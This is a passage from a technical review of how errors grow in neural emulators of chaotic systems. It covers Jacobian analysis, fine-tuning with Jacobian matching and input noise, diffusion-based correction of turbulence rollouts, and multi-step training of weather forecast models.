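Here H is the integration scheme. In the simplest scheme, Euler's, H[N(u)] is N(u), while higher-order schemes evaluate the network several times and average the results. The Jacobian of such an emulator is the identity matrix plus Δt times the Jacobian of H[N(u)]. The identity carries an error forward unchanged, so with Δt = 0.001 every eigenvalue stays close to 1 unless the learned rate of change is extremely sensitive to its input. The Jacobian of a direct network has no built-in identity term to keep its eigenvalues near 1.

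The measured eigenvalues fit this account. The direct models had |λmax| of 1.049 and 1.062, compared with 1.0000 to 1.0003 for the integrated models with the same time step. Dividing ln |λmax| by Δt gives growth rates per unit time of at most 0.34 for the integrated models and of 48 and 60 for the direct models. The direct models' rates are hundreds of times the rate at which the equation amplifies errors.

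Converting to physical time matters because emulators can take steps of different lengths. One integrated model with a step of 0.1 had |λmax| = 1.019, far above the rest of its class. But each of its steps covers a hundred times as much time as theirs, so its growth rate is only 0.19 per unit time, and it remained stable and physically plausible for the whole run.

Under the geometric law with a ≈ 1, an integrated model's error after p steps should be p times its error after one. Ainslie and colleagues plotted the error after 2, 11, 101 and 1,001 steps against the first-step error, and compared each set of points with a line whose slope was the number of steps. The integrated models' points lay on the first two lines, scattered modestly around the third and departed from the fourth in both directions. The direct models' errors followed the same law at first, then grew faster, one after about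 10 steps and the other after about 100. They soon levelled off at the distance between unrelated states.

The departure from the linear law at 1,001 steps is expected, because the derivation requires p Δt to be much smaller than 1 and so holds only for runs well below 1,000 steps. A thousand steps is one time unit, or about a tenth of a Lyapunov time. The linear law therefore describes the part of the rollout before chaos has much effect, when even a perfect copy of the dynamics would barely amplify an error and any exponential curve looks straight.

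It also requires successive one-step errors to be nearly identical, which Ainslie and colleagues justify by noting that the state changes little between steps. If the errors pointed in random directions, they would partly cancel and their sum would grow like the square root of p. Over the first 100 steps, the six FNO models with a reported power-law fit had exponents between 0.92 and 1.00, so these errors hardly cancelled.

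Eigenvalues near 1 are weak evidence of a good emulator, because the emulator f(u) = u, which predicts that nothing ever changes, has every eigenvalue equal to 1. Ainslie and colleagues therefore compare |λmax| with 1.00025, the factor by which the equation's linear terms multiply the fastest-growing wave over one step. The two basic Euler models had values of 1.00018 and 1.00020. Using an Euler integrator does not guarantee values this close to 1. An Euler step applied to the exact linear terms would be unstable, because it would multiply the shortest waves on the grid by about −1,000. The trained networks avoid this instability because they learn a rate of change that is too smooth at short wavelengths, which is itself an error.

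Amplification also explains less of the difference between the two classes than one would expect from the growth rates. After ten steps, the direct FNO had an error of 0.034 and the corresponding Euler model an error of 0.00011, a ratio of 300. The geometric law gives amplification factors of 13 and 10 for their eigenvalues, so most of the gap at that stage must come from the one-step error. This makes sense because an integrator multiplies the network's output, and therefore its error, by Δt. Among the integrated models, too, a smaller eigenvalue does not guarantee a smaller error. After ten steps, an Euler MLP with |λmax| = 1.00001 had 21 times the error of an Euler FNO with |λmax| = 1.00021.

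Ainslie and colleagues warn that a near-neutral spectrum does not guarantee long-term stability, because one-step errors keep adding up. The basic Euler MLP departed from the true trajectory within about 10,000 steps, and several other MLP models drifted into instability later in the run. Short-wavelength errors also add up. Their size after ten steps depended on how much the network introduced at each step, and the Jacobian did not amplify them preferentially.

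The choice of integrator matters more at large time steps. Three of the 27 models use an implicit scheme, which evaluates the network at the new state and so must find that state by iteration. If a disturbance changes at the rate ν, an explicit Euler step multiplies it by 1 + νΔt and an implicit step by 1/(1 − νΔt). With a step of 0.1, the explicit scheme multiplies a wave that decays at rate 30 (ν = −30) by −2, so the wave grows, while the implicit scheme multiplies it by 0.25. The implicit models had lower growth rates and slower error growth than their explicit counterparts at all three time steps tested. At a step of 0.05, the implicit growth rate was 0.004 per unit time, far below the equation's own rate, so part of the implicit models' advantage may be excess damping.

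### State error and KL divergence

This linear law for state error differs from the linear growth of the forward KL in the noisy linear process. The KL law follows from an exact identity and holds over any horizon once the true process has settled, with no condition on the Jacobian. The law for state error is an approximation for small errors, and it holds only when the run is short, the Jacobian is close to the identity and the one-step errors stay nearly constant.

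The emulators in the table of factors show how forward KL differs from rollout error. If we add a little Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every step of both the solver and the emulator, a one-step error of size ε at every true state gives a forward KL over 100 steps of 100 × ε²/(2σ²), whether a is 0.95, 1.0002 or 1.05. The Jacobian does not appear because each term starts from a true state. Without the noise, the rollout errors would be 20ε, 101ε and 2,610ε. Doubling the one-step error doubles each of these rollout errors and quadruples the KL. In a chaotic system, the KL keeps growing at the same rate long after the state error has levelled off.

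### Physical growth and excess growth

Even if training gave an emulator exactly the right Jacobian at every true state, its remaining one-step errors would still grow, because the solver's Jacobians stretch a typical error by a factor of e in each Lyapunov time. An emulator whose errors grew more slowly would have the wrong dynamics. Its forecasts from slightly different starting states would stay too close together, so an ensemble of them would understate how uncertain the future is. For the same reason, an eigenvalue above 1 does not indicate a defect in an emulator of a chaotic system.

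Training can still reduce the one-step errors, but with diminishing returns. In Bangera and Gupta's version of the equation, an error growing at the Lyapunov rate increases by a factor of 1.018 per step. By the geometric law, an emulator with a one-step error of 0.4% then exceeds 50% error after 67 steps. Cutting the one-step error to 0.04% extends this to 179 steps, and each further tenfold cut adds about 130 steps, or 2.3 Lyapunov times.

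The emulator's error grew from 0.4% after one step to more than 50% within four steps. It must have grown by a factor of about 4.6 per step, so almost all of the growth came from the emulator rather than the equation.

To measure the two contributions separately, Bangera and Gupta compute a counterfactual error. They record the emulator's one-step errors along a true trajectory and carry them forward with the solver's Jacobian, Jˢ, in place of the emulator's:

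cₙ₊₁ = Jˢₙcₙ + εₙ, starting from c₀ = 0.

The result, cₙ, is to first order the rollout error of a hypothetical emulator that makes the same one-step errors but propagates them correctly. The amplification ratio, ρ, is the size of the actual rollout error divided by the size of cₙ, both measured after one Lyapunov time. If ρ is near 1, the true dynamics account for nearly all the growth, whereas if ρ is 10, the emulator's own Jacobian has made the error ten times larger than it would be with correct propagation.

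They measured ρ for 21 configurations, combining four chaotic one-dimensional equations, five architectures and two model sizes of roughly 9,000 and 33,000 parameters. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, ρ was 0.93 for the small FNO, 1.0 for the small U-Net (a convolutional network that works at several resolutions), 12 for a residual convolutional network (ResNet) of similar size, and 33 for a transformer. All four were trained on the same trajectories, so this variation comes from the networks.

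All these emulators also compute the next state as u plus a learned correction, which resembles an Euler step. This form alone evidently does not limit error amplification when each step covers 0.25 time units and training does not constrain how sensitive the correction is to u. By contrast, the larger FNO had a ratio of 0.48 on a related equation, so it damped errors that the true dynamics would have preserved.

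### Jacobian matching and input noise

The amplification ratio separated the emulators that fine-tuning could help from those it could not. Bangera and Gupta fine-tuned each emulator on its usual one-step loss plus a penalty on the difference between its Jacobian and the solver's. The penalty applies only along the direction of the emulator's current rollout error, since a mismatch in other directions does not affect that error. They counted a run as improved if the error at one Lyapunov time fell by more than 10%.

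One of the 34 training runs (seeds) with a ratio of at most 1.25 improved, compared with all 20 runs with a ratio of at least 4. In those 20 runs, the error fell on average by a factor of 8 for the small models and 55 for the larger ones. Bangera and Gupta chose the two thresholds after seeing the results, but the separation persists for nearby thresholds and for evaluation at 0.5 or 1.5 Lyapunov times.

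A short calculation explains most of the pattern. The rollout error equals ρ times the counterfactual error, which is proportional to the one-step errors. Fine-tuning brought ρ close to 1 regardless of its initial value. If fine-tuning also multiplies the one-step errors by a factor c, the new rollout error is c/ρ times the old one. An emulator with ρ = 2 therefore meets the 10% criterion only if c stays below 1.8. With ρ = 1 there is no excess to remove, so any loss of one-step accuracy makes the rollout worse. The measured gains followed c/ρ closely, with correlations on a logarithmic scale of 0.88 for the small models and 0.99 for the larger ones. But c is known only after fine-tuning, so the formula cannot be used to predict the gain.

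The next table compares several methods on the small models. Each cell gives the number of runs that improved and, in brackets, the average ratio of the new error to the old.

| Method | ρ at most 1.25 (17 runs) | ρ between 1.25 and 4 (14 runs) | ρ at least 4 (11 runs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More one-step training | 0 (0.97) | 0 (1.08) | 0 (1.50) |
| Input noise | 1 (0.95) | 3 (0.87) | 9 (0.25) |
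| Jacobian matching in random directions | 0 (1.71) | 5 (0.87) | 10 (0.18) |
| Jacobian matching along the error | 0 (1.73) | 9 (0.82) | 11 (0.13) |

Input noise adds small random perturbations to the training inputs but keeps the solver's original next state as the target. It did nearly as well as Jacobian matching and needs no derivatives of the solver. When Bangera and Gupta compared the best checkpoints of each run, matching along the error direction beat noise in 16 of 25 small-model runs, which could be due to chance. In the one larger configuration where they tried both, noise was better in all five runs, by 12% on average, but they had tuned the noise level and not the Jacobian penalty. When ρ was low, noise did no harm, whereas Jacobian matching raised the error by about 70%. Noise is therefore the sensible first choice for most users.

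The success of input noise is less surprising once one expands the loss. Let the noise have variance η² in each coordinate. For small noise, the emulator's output at the perturbed input is approximately f(u) plus J times the perturbation. If the target stays at S(u), the average squared error is about

‖f(u) − S(u)‖² + η²‖J‖²,

where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian. The noise thus acts as a penalty on the sensitivity of the emulator to its input. This helps an emulator that amplifies errors too much, but it also penalises growth that belongs to the physics, so too much noise should produce an emulator that damps everything.

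Kang, Nguyen and Bui-Thanh (2026), in *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching*, analyse a variant that avoids this bias. They also run the solver from the perturbed state and use its output as the target. The extra term then becomes η² times the squared difference between the emulator's and solver's Jacobians, which vanishes when the emulator has the correct sensitivity. This requires a new solver run for every perturbed input, so a fixed archive of trajectories is not enough.

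Ainslie and colleagues propose a penalty that needs no solver derivatives. It multiplies the one-step error by the emulator's own Jacobian and adds the size of the result to the loss. The penalty lowered the exponent of error growth over the first 100 steps for all three explicit integrators they tried with an FNO, for example from 0.96 to 0.92 with Euler's scheme. Several MLP models trained this way still became unstable over the longest runs.

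Matching the Jacobian at every training state does not determine how it changes between or beyond those states. Kang and colleagues address this by matching Jacobians at randomly perturbed states, which also constrains the curvature of the learned dynamics. They tested the method on a version of Lorenz 96 with 396 variables, in which the network replaced one term of the equations. As they increased the external forcing beyond its training value, models trained on trajectories or with ordinary Jacobian matching entered spurious high-amplitude states, while models trained with curvature information kept accurate statistics.

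*Rollout Scheduling for Chaotic Neural ODEs* shows that emulators of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation can be accurate in the short term but unstable in the long term. Its emulators integrate a learned rate of change with a fourth-order scheme, and most of them give useful forecasts for a Lyapunov time or two. Yet all 195 long rollouts failed before 200 Lyapunov times. A rollout counts as failed if it produces a value that is not finite or is more than five times the largest in the reference solution. The error recursion cannot explain these failures on its own, because it describes the emulator only while the emulated state stays close to a true one.

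## Two-dimensional turbulence: leaving the training distribution and being brought back

Emulators of two-dimensional turbulence often drift far from any true state within a few thousand steps. Some remedies move the emulated state back towards μ during the rollout, and others change the training so that the state stays near μ.

### Two flows and their emulators

Pedersen and colleagues study two flows. In Kolmogorov flow, a steady force that varies across the box as a sine wave stirs a fluid in a periodic domain. The Reynolds number, which measures inertia relative to viscosity, is 10,000, high enough for turbulence. Two-layer quasi-geostrophic (QG) flow is a simplified model of the ocean or atmosphere as two stacked layers of fluid in a rotating frame.

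The state of Kolmogorov flow is the vorticity, which measures how fast the fluid rotates locally, on a 64 × 64 grid. For QG flow, the state is a related quantity, potential vorticity, on one 64 × 64 grid per layer. The solvers run on finer grids, 512 × 512 for Kolmogorov flow and 256 × 256 for QG flow, so the emulators never receive the smallest eddies. One emulator step covers two solver steps in Kolmogorov flow and five in QG flow.

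For each flow, Pedersen and colleagues train a U-Net with 48 million parameters and a dilated ResNet with 0.5 million, whose convolutions skip over grid points to cover longer distances. Both networks predict the change from one snapshot to the next. The training set contains 450,000 short trajectories. The loss penalizes squared error at each of four unrolled steps, the first starting from a true snapshot and the other three from the network's own output. Unlike teacher forcing, this trains the network on its own outputs, but only on states at most three of its own steps from a true one.

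The QG U-Net is an exception. When it was trained with four unrolled steps, its rollouts stayed stable for 20,000 to 50,000 steps, so Pedersen and colleagues cut the number of unrolled steps to two to make its stability comparable to that of their other emulators.

Low validation loss was a poor predictor of stability. On Kolmogorov flow, the U-Net was much more accurate than the dilated ResNet over short runs, but its rollouts became unstable sooner. Stability also varied considerably between networks that differed only in their random initial weights.

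### Losing the path and leaving the distribution

In a typical rollout, the mean squared error against the solver grows for a few hundred steps and then levels off at around 1, with the fields scaled to unit variance. By then the emulated eddies are in different places from the solver's, but they still look like turbulence. In Pedersen and colleagues' Kolmogorov example, visible errors appear after about 3,500 steps, and the rollout has diverged completely by step 5,000. Their QG example diverges after about 4,000 steps.

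The early loss of the path is harmless for anyone who wants the statistics of the flow, since two solver runs from slightly different states would also part ways. Melo, Santiago and Lu (2026), in *Learning to Emulate Chaos*, make this precise with the Wasserstein distance W, the least average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. Suppose that the emulator has an invariant measure μ̂ and forgets its starting distribution exponentially fast. If μ̂ₖ is the distribution of its state after k steps, then

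W(μ, μ̂ₖ) ≤ W(μ, μ̂) + Cρᵏ, with ρ < 1.

The last term vanishes as k grows, which leaves only the distance between the two invariant measures, however wrong the individual paths are.

Louw and Ortega (2025), in *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems*, prove that an emulator can keep this remaining error small at every horizon, even for a chaotic system. Their theorem requires the emulator's map and Jacobian to be close to the true ones, and the true system to be structurally stable, meaning that small changes to its equations do not qualitatively change its behaviour. A smooth distribution of starting states must also converge to the invariant measure. Without this last condition, their bound on the error of the forecast distribution grows exponentially, as it does for a single path. Structural stability is hard to verify for turbulence, so the theorem explains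 why accurate statistics are possible but does not guarantee them for a given flow.

The later divergence is harmful because the state leaves the region μ covers. An emulator that blows up has no μ̂ to settle into, so neither result applies to it. *Lazy Diffusion* (2025) attributes the drift in turbulent flows to errors at short wavelengths, which quickly contaminate the large eddies. Pedersen and colleagues also saw fine-grained noise build up in their QG rollouts before the fields grew out of range.

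Dai, Mitra and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this growth comes from chaos in *Staying on the Attractor*, using three-dimensional turbulence, where emulators fail much sooner. The distance between two solver runs grew by a factor of e in 23 emulator steps, and a U-Net emulator failed after a median of 21 steps. In that time, chaos alone would turn a 5% error into roughly 14%, but the energy of a rollout that blew up had grown more than sevenfold.

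They also perturbed true states and compared one step of the solver with one step of the U-Net. The table gives the factor by which each multiplied the perturbation.

| Perturbation | Solver | U-Net |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise, mostly at small scales | 0.417 | 1.04 |
| The emulator's own one-step error | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| The worst direction found for each | 1.036 | 2.86 |

The solver removes more than half of the small-scale noise in one step, while the U-Net retains all of it. The direction in which the U-Net amplifies errors most is almost perpendicular to the solver's, so the network has an instability that the flow does not.

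### Denoising during the rollout

Pedersen and colleagues leave the emulator as it is and repair its output as the rollout proceeds, a process they call thermalization. The repair uses a diffusion model, a type of generative model better known for producing images. During training, one adds Gaussian noise to true snapshots at 1,000 levels, from almost nothing to pure noise, and a network learns to remove it. If y is a snapshot x plus noise of standard deviation η, the best estimate of x in the squared-error sense is

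E[x | y] = y + η² ∇ ln p_η(y),

where p_η is the density of noisy snapshots. The gradient points towards more probable states, so a good denoiser contains a model of μ.

Here the diffusion network has 53 million parameters and trains on single snapshots, independently of the emulator. It also has an extra output, or head, that estimates the noise level of the state it receives. Each step of the rollout then proceeds as follows:

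1. The emulator advances the state.
2. The head estimates how corrupted the new state is, as a noise level s between 1 and 1,000.
3. If s is no higher than a threshold, the rollout continues with the state unchanged.
4. If s exceeds the threshold, the algorithm adds fresh noise of level s and then denoises the result one level at a time, stopping at a second, lower threshold.

The upper threshold is between 6 and 10 and the lower one between 3 and 5, depending on the flow and the network. At level 10 of the standard cosine noise schedule, the noise has a standard deviation about 2.5% of the field's.

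A Gaussian example shows why so little noise can help. Suppose μ is Gaussian and one wave pattern in the field has variance w under μ. Adding noise of variance η² and then denoising completely multiplies the average deviation in that pattern by w/(w + η²). With η = 0.025, a large eddy with w = 1 keeps 99.9% of its deviation, whereas a fine ripple with w = 0.00001 keeps 1.6%. The correction acts mostly on the small scales, where the spurious energy first collects, and barely changes the large eddies. Pedersen and colleagues stop denoising above level zero, so one correction removes less than this.

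### Why denoising moves the state towards μ

The general argument rests on the data-processing inequality, which holds that passing two distributions through the same random process cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Let μ̂ₜ be the distribution of the emulated state after t steps, and let νₛ be the distribution of true snapshots after adding noise of level s. Pedersen and colleagues treat the drifted state as if it were already a noisy true snapshot, and choose the level s* at which νₛ is closest to μ̂ₜ. Exact denoising turns νₛ* into μ, and it turns μ̂ₜ into some corrected distribution μ̃ₜ. Hence

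KL(μ̃ₜ, μ) ≤ KL(μ̂ₜ, νₛ*) ≤ KL(μ̂ₜ, μ).

The second inequality holds because s* can be level zero, where νₛ equals μ. If the accumulated errors are Gaussian, independent between grid points and equally large everywhere, the middle term is zero and one correction restores μ exactly. Emulator errors have spatial structure and depend on the flow, so for them the argument guarantees only that the correction does not increase the divergence.

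The derivation above omits the fresh noise that the algorithm adds before denoising. By the same inequality, adding noise to both μ̂ₜ and μ cannot increase their divergence, and neither can exact denoising afterwards. This version holds at any noise level, but it no longer guarantees that Gaussian errors are corrected exactly.

Both versions of the argument assume a perfect denoiser. The actual network learned only from noisy versions of true snapshots, and Pedersen and colleagues found its noise estimates unreliable once a rollout had diverged, so the correction has to come early. The argument also doesn't cover continuity in time. Replacing the state with a random training snapshot would reduce the divergence from the training distribution to zero, but the new state would have no connection to the one before it. Only the low noise level keeps the denoiser from doing something similar.

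### Stable runs and their cost

With thermalization, all 40 Kolmogorov and 20 QG rollouts stayed stable for 10,000 steps, whichever network was used. Runs with the U-Nets stayed stable for 100,000 steps. The uncorrected emulators mostly failed after roughly 2,000 to 5,000 steps, so the longest corrected runs lasted at least 20 to 50 times as long. Pedersen and colleagues first described the gain as one order of magnitude, then as two in their conference abstract.

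The gain for QG flow looks smaller when the corrected run is compared with the better-trained U-Net. That network lasted 20,000 to 50,000 steps without correction, so the corrected run's 100,000 steps is only two to five times as long. More careful training can sometimes make correction unnecessary. A group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) concludes from its work on autoregressive prediction that deterministic emulators with proper unrolling can match diffusion models, and that both can avoid blowing up altogether.

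Corrections are rare. The QG U-Net needed about 140 "thermalization steps" per 10,000 emulator steps. Pedersen and colleagues use that term both for a single denoising step and for a whole correction, so there was at most one correction per 70 emulator steps on average. Most of the added computation comes from estimating the noise level, which happens at every emulator step and takes 60% as much computation as a U-Net emulator step.

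The corrections did not noticeably change how quickly the flow lost correlation with its earlier states. But after 100,000 steps, the QG fields had consistently less kinetic energy than the solver's. The correction hardly affects the large eddies, so a persistent error in them could explain the deficit, although Pedersen and colleagues suspect the cause is the mismatch between Gaussian noise and the emulator's real errors. They also had to find the two thresholds by brute-force search for each combination of flow and network, and performance depended strongly on the values chosen.

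Because the head receives only one state at a time, it also cannot detect when an emulator's output has stopped changing. A rollout that repeated a realistic snapshot forever would never trigger a correction.

### Noise on the conditioning state

Liu and colleagues address this weakness by modelling pairs of successive states. They first analyse a Markov chain with finitely many states, such as the toy climate of wet and dry days. As before, the conditional error is the one-step divergence averaged over μ, and the out-of-distribution error is the divergence between μ and μ̂.

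Suppose an emulator of the toy climate is correct after wet days but puts the chance of a dry day following another dry day at 0.7 instead of 0.8. Its long-run share of wet days is 0.60 instead of 0.50. One can repair this share without changing the faulty probability by having the emulator draw tomorrow's weather from μ, regardless of today's, with probability r.

| r | Conditional error (nats per day) | Long-run share of wet days | Out-of-distribution error (nats) |
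| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.013 | 0.60 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.58 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.073 | 0.53 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.50 | 0 |

At r = 0.5, the error in the share of wet days is two-thirds smaller, but the conditional error is almost six times as large.

For a fluid, Gaussian noise added to the conditioning state has the same role as r. A little noise hides the fine detail of the previous state, along with any emulator errors smaller than the noise. A noisy emulated state then resembles the noisy true states the model was trained on. As the noise increases, the model depends less on the previous state, and in the limit it draws an independent state from μ.

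Liu and colleagues also derive the minimum cost. If X̃ₜ₋₁ is the noisy version of the previous state Xₜ₋₁, even the best possible predictor that uses X̃ₜ₋₁ has a conditional KL error of

I(Xₜ ; Xₜ₋₁ | X̃ₜ₋₁),

the information about the next state that the clean previous state contains and the noisy one lacks. It is zero without noise. When noise hides today's weather completely in the toy climate, it reaches 0.193 nats, the figure in the last row of the table.

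### The self-refining surrogate

Liu and colleagues' self-refining neural surrogate is a diffusion model of the pair (Xₜ₋₁, Xₜ). In training, each member of the pair receives an independently chosen noise level. The network has to remove the noise from both and estimate both levels, which it does not receive as inputs.

In a rollout, an ordinary U-Net emulator first predicts the next state. The diffusion network estimates the noise levels of the previous state and the prediction, and the algorithm adds fresh noise to each at its estimated level. It then denoises the previous state with the noisy prediction as context, and after that denoises the prediction with the cleaned previous state as context. The order of denoising should not matter in theory, but this order worked best, which Liu and colleagues attribute to numerical bias in the network.

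This removes the need for hand-tuned thresholds. However, the loss trains the network to recognise how much Gaussian noise a state contains, and includes neither the conditional error nor the out-of-distribution error of a rollout. The estimated noise level is therefore a plausible setting for the trade-off, but nothing shows that it is the best one.

On Kolmogorov flow, the refined rollouts kept realistic fields and energy spectra (averaged over 20 starting states) for 15,000 steps. Their long-run consistency was comparable to that of thermalized rollouts, and they matched the solver's autocorrelation and rate of change more closely. Both methods used about two orders of magnitude less computation than a conditional diffusion model that generates every state from pure noise in 200 steps. That model also remained stable, but its fields were too smooth.

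On a quasi-geostrophic (QG) flow with jets, refined rollouts ran for 20,000 steps from five starting states. The public thermalizer code halted on this flow because its noise estimate exceeded a built-in safety limit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning might fix this. Their own model needed a more expressive network than the one that worked for Kolmogorov flow. Their evidence about long-run statistics is mostly visual because estimating a KL divergence between fields with thousands of values takes too much computation.

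### Matching the invariant measure in training

One can also address the trade-off in the training loss, by adding a penalty for the wrong long-run statistics:

loss = one-step error + λ × distance between μ and μ̂.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the emulator's invariant measure changes with every update of the network, so estimating it requires a new long rollout each time. The computation becomes prohibitive if the influence of the starting state fades slowly.

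Melo and colleagues use a substitute that takes less computation. They apply the emulator once to true states and compare the distribution of the results with μ. They compare summary statistics because the full fields have too many dimensions. Jiang and colleagues had earlier used statistics chosen by experts. Melo and colleagues instead train a second network to find statistics on which the two distributions differ as much as possible, while training the emulator to remove the difference. They test two versions, one based on the Sinkhorn divergence (a smoothed optimal-transport distance) and one on a Wasserstein GAN, in which another network acts as a critic.

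For Kolmogorov flow, they trained on a single trajectory with added noise of 30% of the trajectory's standard deviation. The next table gives errors on noise-free test trajectories. The first two result columns are for statistics over 1,000-step rollouts.

| Training loss | Error in histograms of flow statistics | Error in energy spectrum | One-step error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step error only | 0.266 | 0.205 | 0.202 |
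| Plus expert-chosen statistics | 0.239 | 0.193 | 0.203 |
| Plus learned statistics, Sinkhorn | 0.178 | 0.129 | 0.221 |
| Plus learned statistics, Wasserstein GAN | 0.190 | 0.139 | 0.225 |

The Sinkhorn version reduces the two statistical errors by about a third but raises the one-step error by 9%, the same trade-off that Liu and colleagues describe.

Because the penalty covers only one step, it can greatly underestimate the long-run error. In the linear process with the learned coefficient 0.95, one emulator step from μ raises the variance from 5.26 to 5.75, an excess of 9%, but the long-run excess is 95%. If the penalty were zero, μ would be an invariant measure of the emulator, as intended, but a small penalty can accompany a large drift when the emulator has a long memory.

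A penalty of zero does not guarantee that an emulator is accurate. An emulator that returns its input unchanged preserves μ exactly, so its penalty is zero, and only the one-step error rules it out.

### Teaching the emulator how to recover

Dai and colleagues found that this kind of freezing happens in practice. To remedy it, they add training examples from outside the attractor, the set of states that the true flow visits in the long run. They select states from which the emulator is likely to fail and run the solver from each one to obtain the target, as Kang and colleagues do with randomly perturbed states.

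Ordinary input noise and unrolled training use the original trajectory's next state as the target. For small-scale noise, that target is nearly right, since the solver would remove most of the noise within a step. But the solver preserves 94% of a perturbation shaped like the emulator's own error, so the usual target trains the network to erase a deviation that the real flow would carry forward.

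The extra training set has only 242 states. Of these, 132 come from the emulator's own rollouts, and 66 come from a search for perturbations that make the emulator freeze, amplify errors or violate physical constraints. The other 44 are true states perturbed in directions that the solver amplifies or damps. The training targets for each state are four solver steps.

The median time to failure rose from 21 steps to 721. It was 89 steps with unrolled training, 110 with the best competing method, and 47 with fine-tuning on a similar amount of new ordinary solver data. Training with only states from the emulator's own rollouts was not sufficient. The resulting emulator kept its energy within bounds for 674 steps but had frozen by step 86, a failure that a test based on energy would miss.

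The most stable emulator had the worst one-step validation loss of all the U-Nets, 1.7 times that of the original. Amplification in the worst direction was a better indicator of stability, at 1.01 for this emulator and 2.86 for the original. Across seven configurations, those with lower amplification almost always failed later (rank correlation −0.93), though seven points are too few to establish a general rule.

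Over the first 200 steps, the retrained network's enstrophy (mean squared vorticity) still reached 7.4 times the solver's value, compared with 932 times for the original emulator. Like the original, the retrained network preserved small-scale noise that the solver would damp. Thermalization removes mainly this kind of error, so it might work well combined with retraining.

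## Weather and climate: ten days against ten years

A weather emulator and a climate emulator can be nearly the same network, with the same variables and six-hour step. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, while a ten-year climate run takes about 14,600. Forecast users want to know where a storm will be on a given day. According to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), the atmosphere loses most of the information in its starting state after about two weeks, so nobody can expect a climate run to follow the true path. Its users need the right averages, seasons and extremes. The main concern is therefore rollout error in a forecast and the gap between μ and μ̂ in a climate run.

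### Fewer and longer steps

The simplest way to limit error accumulation is to feed the output back less often. Pangu-Weather, a 2023 emulator from Huawei, has four networks for steps of different lengths, the longest 24 hours (*Searth Transformer*, 2026). The others cover 1, 3 and 6 hours, and a forecast always uses the longest step that fits in the time remaining. A 31-hour forecast therefore takes three steps (24 + 6 + 1) instead of 31 one-hour steps.

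A longer step does not always improve the forecast, because it is harder to predict. Under the geometric law for rollout error, four six-hour steps with an amplification factor of 1.1 accumulate 1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.33 = 4.6 times the error of one step. A 24-hour network therefore forecasts the next day better only if its one-step error is less than 4.6 times that of the six-hour network.

This approach requires training several networks. Pangu-Weather's forecast for hour 24 comes from a single step of one network, while its forecast for hour 23 takes six steps in total from the other three. Parthipan and colleagues warn that such forecasts can be inconsistent in time.

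In *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud*, Cai and Lin (2026) tested the extreme case, in which the emulator jumps straight to the target time. On weather around Taiwan, the error of these direct predictions grew much more slowly with lead time than that of a rollout. But a direct model that Parthipan and colleagues trained on global weather data did worse than their rollouts for the first ten days. Removing the feedback helps only if the direct model is accurate enough over the longer jump.

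ECMWF chose 24-hour steps for AIFS-SUBS, which forecasts up to six weeks ahead and was running experimentally by December 2026. A six-week forecast therefore takes 42 steps instead of the 168 needed with 6-hour steps. Users get only one state per day, and the grid is coarser, at about 1 degree instead of 0.25. From week 2 to week 6, the model matches the probabilistic skill of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and has markedly smaller biases. It also skilfully forecasts the cloud signal of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a slow eastward-moving pattern of tropical storms, for about eight days longer.

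### Training through several steps

GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, keeps the six-hour step and changes the training. After ordinary one-step training, its developers fine-tuned the network on rollouts of two steps, then three, and so on up to twelve. With two steps, the loss is

‖f(x₀) − x₁‖² + ‖f(x̂₁) − x₂‖², where x̂₁ = f(x₀).

A small change in a weight w of the network affects the second prediction in two ways. It changes how the network responds to x̂₁, and it changes x̂₁ itself:

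dx̂₂/dw = ∂f/∂w (at x̂₁) + J(x̂₁) · ∂f/∂w (at x₀)

Full unrolling uses both terms, so the network can learn to make a first prediction that leads to a more accurate second one. The pushforward trick, which Brandstetter, Worrall and Welling introduced in 2022 for emulators of partial differential equations, drops the last term. It treats x̂₁ as a fixed input, so the network learns only to recover from the errors already in x̂₁. *When Do Autoregressive Sequence Models Forecast Physical Wavefields?* (2026) describes this kind of remedy as exposing the model to rollout-like states.

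The pushforward trick needs only enough memory for one training step. Full unrolling must store every step's intermediate values or recompute them, and *Searth Transformer* attributes GraphCast's limit of twelve training steps to hardware. Twelve steps cover three days, so a ten-day forecast runs 28 steps past the longest rollout in training.

ECMWF's emulators use full unrolling. ECMWF trained AIFS Single, which makes one forecast at a time, with 260,000 one-step updates, followed by about 7,900 updates in which the rollout grew from one step to twelve (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025, *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*). It trained the ensemble version with 300,000 one-step updates, followed by about 105,000 with two or more steps (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024, *AIFS-CRPS*).

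Cai and Lin's Self-Output Fine-Tuning (SOFT) resembles a two-step pushforward. A frozen copy of the emulator makes the first prediction, and the emulator learns to predict the true next state from that prediction. Cai and Lin compared SOFT with other methods at the same computational budget, so full unrolling got fewer updates. One alternative, a replay buffer, stores states from the emulator's earlier rollouts and reuses them as training inputs. The table shows the mean absolute error in the temperature two metres above the ground after seven days, in °C.

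| Training | Taiwan region | Europe | North America |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step only | 3.03 | 5.25 | 5.30 |
| Plus full unrolling | 2.90 | 4.83 | 5.08 |
| Plus replay buffer | 2.73 | 4.57 | 4.73 |
| Plus Gaussian input noise | 2.69 | 5.07 | 4.89 |
| Plus SOFT | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.66 |

SOFT beat full unrolling in all three regions, but the replay buffer did better than SOFT in Europe. Nobody has yet shown that the ranking holds for a global emulator.

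Freezing the copy can make fine-tuning overcorrect. In the linear process, suppose the true coefficient is 0.9 and the frozen copy's is 0.95. The copy turns x₀ into 0.95x₀, while the average true state after two steps is 0.81x₀. Fine-tuning therefore moves the coefficient to 0.81/0.95 = 0.853, which replaces an overestimate with an underestimate of about the same size. With the pushforward trick, the inputs change along with the emulator, and the coefficient settles at 0.9.

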